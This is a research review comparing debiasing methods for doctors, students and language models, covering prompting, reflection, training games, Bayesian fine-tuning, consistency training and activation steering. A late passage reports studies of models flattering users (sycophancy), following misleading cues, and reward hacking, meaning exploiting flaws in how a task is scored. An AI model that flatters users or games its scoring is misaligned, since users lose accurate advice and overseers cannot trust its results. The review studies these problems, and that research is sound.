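*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an example in which a model read about Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for one estimate, the model gave 2%. When asked in a separate conversation for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The five numbers may be one estimate with others placed around it rather than a range of opinions.

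Jhang then tested whether such requests improve accuracy. Four models solved problems with exact answers, either updating a probability on new evidence or combining the success rates of two groups. The second kind came in two versions, one giving the success rates and the other the corresponding failure rates. The table shows errors in percentage points, and the last row shows how much the answers differed between the two versions.

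| | One answer | Step-by-step arithmetic | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a probability | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Combining success rates | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Effect of wording | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking the models for weights as well as estimates increased all three errors compared with asking for estimates alone. The request for weights must have led the models to produce worse estimates, because replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

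Asking for weighted estimates instead of one answer doubled the error in updating probabilities but reduced the error in combining success rates. That reduction depended on one model, Gemma 4 26B, without which the average error would have risen by 2.8 points. Working through the arithmetic was far more accurate than either kind of multiple estimate, which is unsurprising for problems with a known method of solution.

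In an earlier part of the study, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100%. When gpt-oss-120b had to give five weighted estimates, its answers were about 11 points further from 100% than when it gave one. Asking for five different numbers may lead a model to doubt an answer that is certain. The effect depends on the model, since Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were about 4 points closer to 100% with five estimates than with one.

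Asking for each estimate in a separate conversation would stop earlier numbers from influencing later ones. It still wouldn't make one model equivalent to several people, because every copy has had the same training. If one copy dates a bridge's opening 20 years too late, the others will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it.

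## Medical diagnosis and engineering decisions

Medical diagnosis and engineering decisions depend more on facts than on values, and both depend heavily on what the person already knows. Feedback can also be late or missing. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, and an engineer who chooses a poor database design may have changed jobs before it fails. If instructions to reason open-mindedly fail on such tasks, value content can't explain the failure, but the lack of feedback might.

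### Training doctors to look for bias

Medical educators have promoted cognitive forcing strategies, rules that make a doctor stop and check for a particular bias. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported a trial with 191 final-year medical students. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 students learned about two biases. One was stopping the search after finding one problem, which can lead a doctor to treat a broken hand and miss a dislocated finger. The other was availability bias, which favours diagnoses that come easily to mind. The students practised on example cases and then heard the right answers. The other 46 had that time for private study.

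More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed the same six test cases from a description and an X-ray or heart tracing.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second problem when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Reported a second problem when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon but correct diagnosis | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, and the researchers assigned students by rotation instead of at random, so a modest benefit remains possible. But both groups reported a second problem more often when there was none than when there was one. The students seem to have been willing to keep looking, but unable to read the images well enough to know what was there.

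In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which prompted participants to consider whether they were sure, what information was lacking, what the opposite would be, and what the worst case was. The researchers randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten cases with or without it. The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1. About three-quarters of the people who started gave incomplete or unusable answers, which left only 76 to analyse.

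In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist while thinking aloud liked it, and some made safer plans for the patient even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. The trial counted only correct answers, so it would have missed this benefit. Only one participant correctly answered the trial's case about base rates, and that person didn't have the checklist. In Stanovich's terms, the others may have lacked the rule, which a prompt to consider the opposite doesn't teach.

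More general advice has had similar results. In three experiments, researchers told some participants to be careful and thorough and others to go as quickly as possible, and the two groups were equally accurate. But training has occasionally worked. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which Jenkins taught mental health professionals about biases and ways to counter them. The professionals then made fewer errors in written cases about bipolar disorder in children.

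### Going back to the case

Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues developed a different method, called deliberate reflection. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* sets out the steps. The doctor reads the case and gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and any expected findings that are missing. The doctor then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

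Suppose a man has chest pain and an abnormal ECG, and his doctor first suspects a heart attack. When she reviews the case, she notices that the pain eases when he leans forward. That fits poorly with a heart attack but well with pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A forcing strategy would have reminded her that her first diagnosis might be too obvious. Deliberate reflection leads her to the detail that counts against it, but this helps only if she knows what the detail means.

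In one of Mamede and colleagues' experiments, doctors in training saw some cases and then diagnosed new ones that looked similar but had different causes. The earlier cases misled them, and reflecting on the new ones improved their accuracy. In another, careful analysis helped these doctors only with complex cases and medical students only with simple ones. This is what we would expect if reflection helps people use knowledge they already have, since the doctors could solve the simple cases without reflecting and the students didn't know enough to solve the complex ones.

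Reflection has improved students' diagnoses in some studies but not in others. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection improved students' diagnoses of skin conditions but hardly changed their confidence, which matched their accuracy no better than before. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, had 186 students diagnose invented cases from first impressions or with a short or long guided reflection. Neither form of reflection made them more accurate.

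Reviews of the field are more favourable than the forcing-strategy trials. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making*, found that most attempts to reduce bias in health decisions worked at least partly. But their review covered decisions by patients as well as doctors, and an attempt that partly works can reduce bias without improving diagnosis. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* cites two reviews of interventions to improve diagnostic accuracy, both of which placed deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful.

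Doctors also need a reason to reconsider a diagnosis. In most of these experiments, the researchers made people reflect on every case, often with the written description still in front of them. When Monteiro and colleagues let doctors in training choose which cases to review, the doctors changed their diagnosis in only 8% of the cases they had got wrong. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) reports that experts want hospitals to give doctors systematic feedback on their diagnoses. With that feedback, doctors would at least know which cases to review.

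### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors make mistakes. Some blame bias, citing reviews of past errors. Graber and colleagues, for example, examined 100 diagnostic errors and linked about two-thirds to a bias, most often ending the search for a diagnosis too soon. If bias does cause these errors, doctors should make fewer of them once they learn to recognise biases.

Sherbino and colleagues questioned this account after their trial, and some of them later argued that missing knowledge causes more of the errors. Experienced doctors generally make fewer errors than junior ones, and in several studies correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones. The second finding is weak evidence because doctors diagnose easy cases both faster and more accurately.

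Hindsight bias is a stronger objection to the reviews of past errors. Zwaan and colleagues gave experts on diagnostic error descriptions of cases with two equally likely diagnoses, and asked which biases the doctor had shown. The experts hardly agreed. When the description ended with a test showing that the doctor had chosen wrongly, they found twice as many biases in the same reasoning. The same effect probably inflated the count of biases in reviews like Graber's, where the reviewers knew that every case had ended in an error.

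O'Sullivan and Schofield reply that their cases needed no advanced knowledge and doctors still got most of them wrong. This doesn't settle the matter, because their base-rate case required a basic rule of probability, which is also knowledge.

When a doctor knows about pericarditis but doesn't think of it, the error could be explained by bias or by a gap in how she has organised her knowledge. Researchers also compared two checklists directly. One contained questions such as "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" and had no significant benefit. The other listed 25 possible diagnoses for the case and improved accuracy. It may have done so by giving people the answer, which is useful in a clinic but gives little evidence of whether they were biased beforehand.

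### Exam questions with a wrong answer suggested

A misleading hint can show whether a language model uses its extensive medical knowledge. In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024), Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues added one sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The sentence favoured a wrong answer, for example by saying that doctors had most often made that diagnosis in past cases or that most colleagues believed it. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by about five percentage points on average when the sentence was added. The drop was larger for most weaker models.

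A short warning about the particular bias recovered between 3.5 and 6.5 points in five of the six models. GPT-4 did best when it also saw one example of a biased answer and one of a correct answer. Its average on the biased questions then rose to 75.2%, higher than its score on the original questions, so the examples must have done something besides cancel the bias, such as showing it how to approach an exam question. Schmidgall and colleagues don't report GPT-4's score on the original questions with the same examples.

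*HALF* (2025) updated these results by repeating the questions with newer models, and progress was uneven. The o4-mini model answered 92% of the original questions correctly and lost only 1.9 points on average when given the hints, but DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when the hint concerned what doctors usually diagnose.

Warning a model about cognitive biases can change what it writes far more than what it recommends. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) told a GPT model to "keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" in ten clinical cases. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, but the bias in its recommendations fell by only 6.9%.

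### Patients who have already decided

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned the same exam questions into conversations. GPT-4o-mini played a patient who believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it, without leaving out the others. After three rounds, the model being tested had to choose an answer. Six models, all old by late 2026, scored 7 to 39 percentage points lower than they did when the patient favoured no diagnosis.

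Zuo and colleagues tried three prompts. The averages here are calculated from their published results for each model in the biased consultations.

| Prompt | Models that improved | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consider all relevant medical aspects | 6 of 6 | +4.2 points |
| Identify possible bias in what the patient says | 4 of 6 | +1.2 points |
| Separate objective facts from the patient's opinions, then decide | 2 of 6 | −2.3 points |

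The vaguest prompt helped most, while the most detailed procedure made results worse, possibly because the patient's bias lay mainly in which true symptoms they stressed. Sorting facts from opinions leaves all those symptoms classed as facts, whereas asking the model to consider everything directs its attention to the neglected ones. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found a similar weakness when clinical notes contained stigmatising language. Telling a model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding worked worse than asking it to reason step by step, because models were poor at spotting the language they had to remove.

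Passing the finished conversation to a reasoning model, o1-mini, helped much more, raising accuracy in biased consultations by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models. Zuo and colleagues describe this as recovering the accuracy lost to bias, but o1-mini was also better at diagnosis when the patient was unbiased. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, they report a recovery of 139%, yet the accuracy gap between biased and unbiased consultations shrank only from 7.0 points to 5.5. The gap grew for GPT-4o. For GPT-3.5 it fell from 39 points to about 15, so the patient's bias affected o1-mini's diagnoses much less than GPT-3.5's.

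### Adding detail to the prompt

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, varied the amount of detail in prompts that tested 45 models for eight biases. They used five versions of each of 220 everyday scenarios, such as someone deciding whether to fly just after hearing about a plane crash. The first version gave only the question. The second added context and stated the task clearly, the third listed the steps to take, and the fourth described a good answer with words such as "objective" and "fair". The fifth added true background information.

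The table shows how often the models gave the biased answer, averaged over all 45.

| Bias | Bare question | Clear task | Steps listed | Good answer described | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 28% | 18% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Framing | 53% | 49% | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Overattribution | 33% | 42% | 48% | 45% | 46% |
| Average of all eight | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% | 35% |

Seven of the eight biases were weaker in the fullest version than in the bare one, though average bias fell by less than five points. The exception was overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances might explain it. In one scenario, a qualified job candidate seemed irritable, and Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew the models' attention to the irritability.

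The background facts made no difference on average once the prompt had described a good answer, so lack of information doesn't seem to have been the main problem in these scenarios. However, the scoring counted any answer other than the biased one, even an irrelevant one, as resisting bias. Part of the improvement may therefore come from longer prompts producing less definite answers.

### Stating the rules before deciding

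Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, tested whether models do better when they first state the principles that apply. They used 2,368 pairs of two-option engineering dilemmas. The versions in each pair differed only in a biasing remark, such as a comment that storing passwords as plain text is "so much easier to manage, right?" They used a logic program to confirm that the remark didn't change which option was right. They then gave the pairs to six inexpensive models and counted how often a model's choice changed between versions.

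| Added instruction | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Don't let any cognitive bias influence you | 10.3% |
| You are an unbiased software engineer | 10.2% |
| Both of the last two | 8.3% |
| State the relevant best practices, then apply them | 7.2% |
| Best practices, plus the warning about bias | 6.3% |

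The successful instruction required the model to begin its explanation with the relevant best practices and then use them to justify the decision. For the password dilemma, a model might first write that systems should never store passwords in readable form. This gives it a reason, independent of how the user feels about convenience, to choose the safer option.

Sovrano and colleagues emphasise that the best combination halved the rate, but the two general appeals together lowered it from 12.9% to 8.3%, about two-thirds of the total reduction. The appeals had no significant effect on any single bias, but together they had a significant effect when the researchers pooled the results across biases. The researchers compared each instruction with no instruction, not with the other instructions, so the extra benefit of the best practices is less certain than the table suggests. A lower rate also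 doesn't guarantee better decisions, since a model that picks the wrong option in both versions counts as unbiased.

The result for open-ended answers is weaker still. Sovrano and colleagues removed the two options from 40 dilemmas for each of two models, asked "What do you suggest?", and had people judge whether the advice changed. The share that changed fell from 40% with the plain prompt to 27.5% with the best-practices prompt for GPT-4o-mini, and from 40% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B, with intervals that include no improvement. They also chose dilemmas on which the best-practices prompt had already succeeded and the plain prompt had failed. That selection favours the best-practices prompt, so a random sample might show a smaller difference or none.

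The best practices can't have given the models rules they lacked, because the models wrote them. In another condition, the researchers added the rules from their logic program to the prompt, and the rate was 7.6%, almost the same as when the models wrote their own. The models apparently knew the relevant principles but, like doctors who benefit from reflection, had to be prompted to apply them. The instruction also never asked them to doubt anything or to argue for the other option.

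Hindsight bias was the exception. When a dilemma revealed how an earlier decision had turned out, asking the models for best practices didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse. The rules from the logic program reduced it more than any other method. Sovrano and colleagues think the models chose principles that justified the outcome they had read about. Zwaan's experts did something similar when they learned that a doctor had been wrong.

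## Training that has to carry over to new tasks

Sovrano and colleagues' instruction to begin with best practices helped models only while it was in the prompt, and many of the doctors who reflected on a diagnosis did so because a researcher had told them to. Training is supposed to teach people or models something they will use without a reminder, including on problems they didn't practise.

*Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes near transfer, to problems much like those in the lesson, from far transfer, to problems that have the same structure but look unrelated. Suppose a student learns to ignore sunk costs by discussing whether having paid for a ticket is a reason to sit through a bad film. She would show near transfer if she then walked out of a dull concert, and far transfer if, ten years later, she closed a failing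 branch office despite the millions her company had spent on it.

### What courses achieve on average

The review by Swaryandini and colleagues gives the best overall estimate for people. They combined 160 results from 41 studies and found that teaching reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if teaching had no effect.

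Even this modest estimate may be too high. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, so flaws in their design or reporting could have distorted the results. Researchers may also have left some disappointing results unpublished. The review also doesn't establish how well the lessons carry over outside the classroom.

Some biases, such as representativeness, were harder to reduce than others. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, people may guess that a shy man who loves books is a librarian rather than a salesman, although there are far more salesmen. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the reviewers write that teaching hardly changed confirmation bias, but training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence.

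Perhaps this is because people can tell from feedback on overconfidence how large a correction to make. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time can lower her confidence by 20 points, but if she learns that a belief was wrong, she doesn't necessarily learn which evidence she failed to look for.

### A detective game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions*, by Morewedge and colleagues, reports much larger effects from a single session. In each of two experiments, about 240 people either played a computer game for roughly an hour or watched a half-hour video. The first experiment covered the belief that one is less biased than other people, the habit of explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances, and confirmation bias. The second covered anchoring, representativeness, and the assumption that other people think as one does.

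In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that can reveal each bias. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player gets feedback on those decisions and practises on new problems. The video offers explanations and advice but no practice. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from their starting level.

| | Straight after | Two or three months later |
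|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 35% |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 24% |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so practice at taking the tests may explain some of the improvement. The comparison between the game and the video avoids this problem, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to one or the other. But the game lasted twice as long, so its advantage may not come only from feedback and practice.

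In the first experiment, the video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did. Viewers' scores on a recognition test rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, and players' from 36 to 59. Yet the players' own bias fell more, so learning to recognise a bias evidently isn't enough to avoid it.

Morewedge and colleagues also tested players on six kinds of confirmation bias, three of which the game had taught. Immediately after playing, they had improved by almost 0.8 standard deviations on both the taught and the untaught kinds. Two months later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught kinds and 0.65 on the others, though the two sets did not differ significantly after adjusting for starting scores. If the difference was real, some of the later improvement may have come from something other than the game, such as familiarity with the tests, because we wouldn't expect a lesson to last longer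 on material it didn't cover.

It is also unclear whether all three untaught kinds were new to the players. One seems to have been Wason's four-card puzzle, which a later paper describes as one that the game teaches. In a typical version, the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people turn over A and 4 to test it, but only A and 7 can show that the rule is false.

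### A decision students didn't know was a test

That later paper is *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). Business students in Paris played the detective game and separately solved a case in one of their ordinary classes. Nobody told them that the two were connected.

In the case, the student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. The first graph alone looks inconclusive. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in that day's cold weather.

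Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were 19% less likely to make the wrong choice, although most of them still made it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave this figure as 29%, but the journal's abstract now gives it as 19%. Students who had played the training game more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played it within the previous 11 days.

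The students chose their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have signed up earlier. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked at 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. These students were probably more alike, and the difference among them was larger, at 48% against 73%.

It is less certain that the training made students search more fairly. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the evidence that should have decided the question. They may simply have become more cautious. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but a person can be confident in a decision and still dislike risk. A second version of the case,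 in which racing was the right choice, would help settle this.

### Training people who assess national risks

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, made the racing case part of the training, as a group exercise after a 15-minute lecture on bias. They recruited 118 master's students and 71 people who had contributed to a European country's assessment of risks such as floods and pandemics, more than half of all such analysts there.

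Both groups gave fewer biased answers afterwards, on questions about national risks as well as on everyday ones. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on the everyday questions, but they improved by a similar amount. Even after training, they gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

Everyone took the second test on the same day as the lesson, and there was no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson rather than practice, or whether it lasted. The test used puzzles like the four-card problem, so we also don't know whether the analysts' risk assessments improved.

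On average, people also became slightly more willing to admit that they were biased. Wilson and Brekke thought people had to be aware of a bias to correct it, but the people whose view of themselves changed most were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell most.

### A term of practice

In *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) studied a much longer course. They compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes at the same university. The course taught five rules, including not to count sunk costs and not to infer a cause from a correlation alone.

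The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case that most students already got right, such as someone who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already put into it. Students committed to the rule and learned a short saying, such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". For the rest of the term, they met harder cases that mixed the rules. When a student got one wrong, the teacher compared it with the easy case.

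Bishop and colleagues asked the students to rate how strongly stated facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason to accept it) to 7 (very strong reason). In one question, Moldova's crime rate had fallen after a new law, and the conclusion was that the law had worked. Two other questions contained reasonable arguments, to check whether the course had just made students doubt everything.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the 397 students answered new questions of the same kind. The table shows how many points lower the trained students' ratings were than the other students', calculated from the published averages for these 94.

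| Argument | Start of term | End of term | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers a cause from a correlation | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Ignores that extreme results tend to be followed by ordinary ones | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Counts sunk costs | 0.8 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Ignores better alternatives | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Expects luck to even out | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Reasonable arguments (average of two) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

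The effects on sunk costs and alternatives were still large after 16 months. The effect on extreme results is less convincing. By then the trained students also rated reasonable arguments 0.6 points lower, so general scepticism could account for more than half of the remaining 1.1-point difference. The course made little difference to the belief that luck evens out, but most students already rejected that argument before the term began.

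Students chose which class to take, but the classes started with similar scores on most questions, so self-selection probably doesn't explain such large gains. The follow-up is weaker evidence because only 28 trained students answered it. Its questions also used a familiar format, and one of the researchers asking them was the students' former teacher. A student might remember the rule about sunk costs when she sees that format but forget it when her own business is losing money.

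The course probably worked so well partly because it taught simple rules that students already accepted in easy cases. They mainly had to learn to recognise the harder cases where the rules also applied. Bishop and colleagues favour this explanation, but the course also included grades, memorable sayings and months of feedback, and their experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of teaching simple rules.

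### Learning to consider the opposite

Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *'Consider the Opposite'*, tried to isolate the effect of feedback. Their 132 university students first took a test of confirmation bias. One of the five groups then received no teaching, while the other four watched a video about considering the opposite. After the video, one group did nothing more, one practised without feedback, one practised and then saw the correct answers, and one practised and then saw fully worked solutions.

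Students who received feedback did better on later confirmation-bias problems than those who didn't. Worked solutions helped no more than correct answers alone. On a transfer test with other biases, the researchers found no differences among the groups, including the one that received no teaching.

This is only weak evidence that the lesson can't transfer. With about 26 students per group, a comparison between two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, three times the average effect in Swaryandini and colleagues' review. Scores on the first test also depended heavily on chance, so they were a poor guide to how good the students were at the start or how much they had improved. Van Brussel and colleagues got the same pattern for learning when they repeated the analysis with selected questions, but they hadn't planned this second analysis.

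Considering the opposite may also be the wrong method for some other biases, because it can't supply a rule that a student doesn't know. So if the training doesn't transfer, students may have forgotten the method, not thought to use it, or used it where it couldn't help.

Van Peppen and colleagues compared four kinds of practice, including one in which students studied correct and incorrect solutions side by side. The 170 students improved after the lesson and improved further after a delay, but no kind of practice produced better transfer than the others. In earlier studies, such teaching had consistently failed to produce far transfer.

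### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

Researchers can train a language model on thousands of examples and choose exactly what it should imitate. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In their main task, a user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the program has to work out which of these matter to the user.

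The program starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences. After each choice, it updates them:

P(preferences | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | preferences) × P(preferences | earlier choices)

It then recommends the flight with the highest expected value, given those probabilities. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models without special training often rely on a simple assumption, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

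The program's recommendations are better examples of how to reason than the flights users actually chose, even when the recommendations are wrong, because they follow from the evidence available so far. Suppose a user's first choice was both the cheapest flight and the fastest. Nothing yet shows whether price or speed matters more to that user. If the next options include a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, the user's choice depends on information the model doesn't have.

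*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training in Qiu and colleagues' models. Gemma-2 9B made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time after training to imitate it, and 69% of the time after training on users' actual choices. Without either, it did little better than chance (33%). This measure favours the model trained to imitate the program, since it counts agreement with the program and not with the user.

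But the imitating model had learned more than which flight to name. When it was wrong, it tended to pick the program's second choice, and it made more mistakes when the program itself was uncertain. Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode the program's beliefs more accurately from its internal activity than from that of the model trained on users' choices. When they copied those beliefs into the model trained on users' choices, its answers matched the program's more often, but still less often than the imitating model's did.

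Qiu and colleagues found that the skill carried over to new domains, such as hotels and online shopping. Like choosing flights, these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices. Other tasks may need a new teacher. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) applies a similar method to film recommendations, hidden logic circuits and a word game, using a different version of the Bayesian program for each.

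To build such a program, researchers have to list the possible answers and say how likely each piece of evidence would be if each answer were true. They can do that for flights, but not for whether inheritance is fair. Bayesian teaching could therefore help with value-laden questions only if its effects carried over from very different tasks (far transfer), which the flight experiments don't test.

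### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training doesn't need answer labels or error-free training examples. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, first had GPT-3.5 answer a question normally. They then added a cue, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning despite the cue, even when that reasoning was wrong.

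The researchers trained the model on suggested answers only, then tested it on new questions with eight other biases. The table shows some of these biases in percentage points. Most are measured as how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue favoured it. The middle column shows the effect of the same amount of further training without cues.

| Bias | Before | Training without cues | Consistency training |
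|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight other biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The 86% reduction for suggested answers is near transfer, from old questions to new ones. The average reduction of 37% for the other biases is more surprising, though training without cues achieved a 12% reduction. Varied practice seems to have helped, since the average reduction was only 20% when Chua and colleagues used a single version of the suggested answer instead of many paraphrases.

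Training barely reduced the effect of option order, perhaps because reordering adds no text for the model to ignore. It also did little to help the model resist written arguments for a wrong answer, whose flaws the model has to find.

These tests can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. In the "Are you sure?" test, for example, Chua and colleagues used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

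Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this possibility with four training methods and two small models. Before training, the models often followed a cue when they didn't know the answer, whether the cue was right or wrong. Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, so the models learned to give cues less weight but not to judge which ones to trust. This is a poor substitute for open-mindedness, since a user who suggests an answer may know something the model doesn't.

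How well the training worked also depended on where the cue appeared. Gupta and colleagues always put it before the question during training. One of their methods, which *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also uses, trains a model's internal activity to stay the same with and without the cue. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method removed 82% of the harmful effect of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the effect of similarly persuasive cues placed after them. Chua and colleagues had varied the position during training, which may help explain their better results.

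Training a model to behave consistently can strengthen a bias it already shows reliably. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that this training increased sycophancy but reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Reward hacking varied much more than sycophancy between models given the same prompts. If a model already flatters users in most situations, training it to behave more uniformly may remove the exceptions.

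### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out what to change by writing pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. For example, one prompt described earlier cases as a reliable guide to future performance, and the other called them unreliable. The researchers averaged the differences in internal activity between the paired prompts to find a direction associated with the bias, and could then push the model's activity in the opposite direction.

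Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B did almost as well as before on 25 tests of other abilities, but steering Qwen2.5-72B against biases such as anchoring lowered its performance by as much as 19 percentage points.

Written advice had less consistent effects. It greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose the first option in a list, but made judgments involving anchors or sunk costs slightly worse. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the comparison prompt appears to have encouraged the bias rather than giving no advice.

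Steering doesn't obviously solve the problem of transfer. The directions for the two models were almost unrelated, so researchers would have to find them again for each new model. Different biases also needed different steering strengths at different layers, so researchers have to know what kind of bias to expect. Since the directions come from prompts that recommend or discourage a shortcut, steering may work partly like an instruction that the model can't overlook. It also works only while it is switched on.

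### Comparing people with models

People and models both improve most clearly on problems like the ones they practised. We can't tell from the figures which of them learns better, because an effect of 0.26 standard deviations depends on how much students differ from one another, and a single model has no comparable spread. The amount of practice also differs, since Chua and colleagues used 10,000 examples to teach the model to resist cues, while players of the detective game had about an hour.

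Near and far transfer are also harder to define for models than for people. A student who has learned to distrust hints would probably recognise one at the bottom of the page, but for some models, moving the cue below the answer options removed most of the training's effect. Yet Chua and colleagues' model improved on misleading examples that looked quite different from a user's suggestion. Researchers therefore can't assume that a task is close to the training just because the two look similar to people.

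The evidence for far transfer is mixed for both people and models. The racing case is the best evidence for people, but it is a single decision and its explanation is disputed. Among models, Jhaveri and colleagues' fine-tuning on number games helped the larger model with the Blicket test, while Raj and colleagues' fine-tuning against stereotypes did almost nothing without a prompt. Varied training may help both people and models. The paraphrases made a large difference in Chua and colleagues' experiment, and Swaryandini and colleagues' review found that courses on several biases worked better than courses on one, although those courses may have differed in other ways.

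People gradually lose some of what they learn. In the first detective-game experiment, the reduction in confirmation bias fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.58 within two months. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters kept a benefit for most of a year, but they were making forecasts throughout. A fine-tuned model doesn't forget this way, because its parameters stay the same until someone changes them. But further training can weaken what it has learned, and a replacement model may need the same training again.
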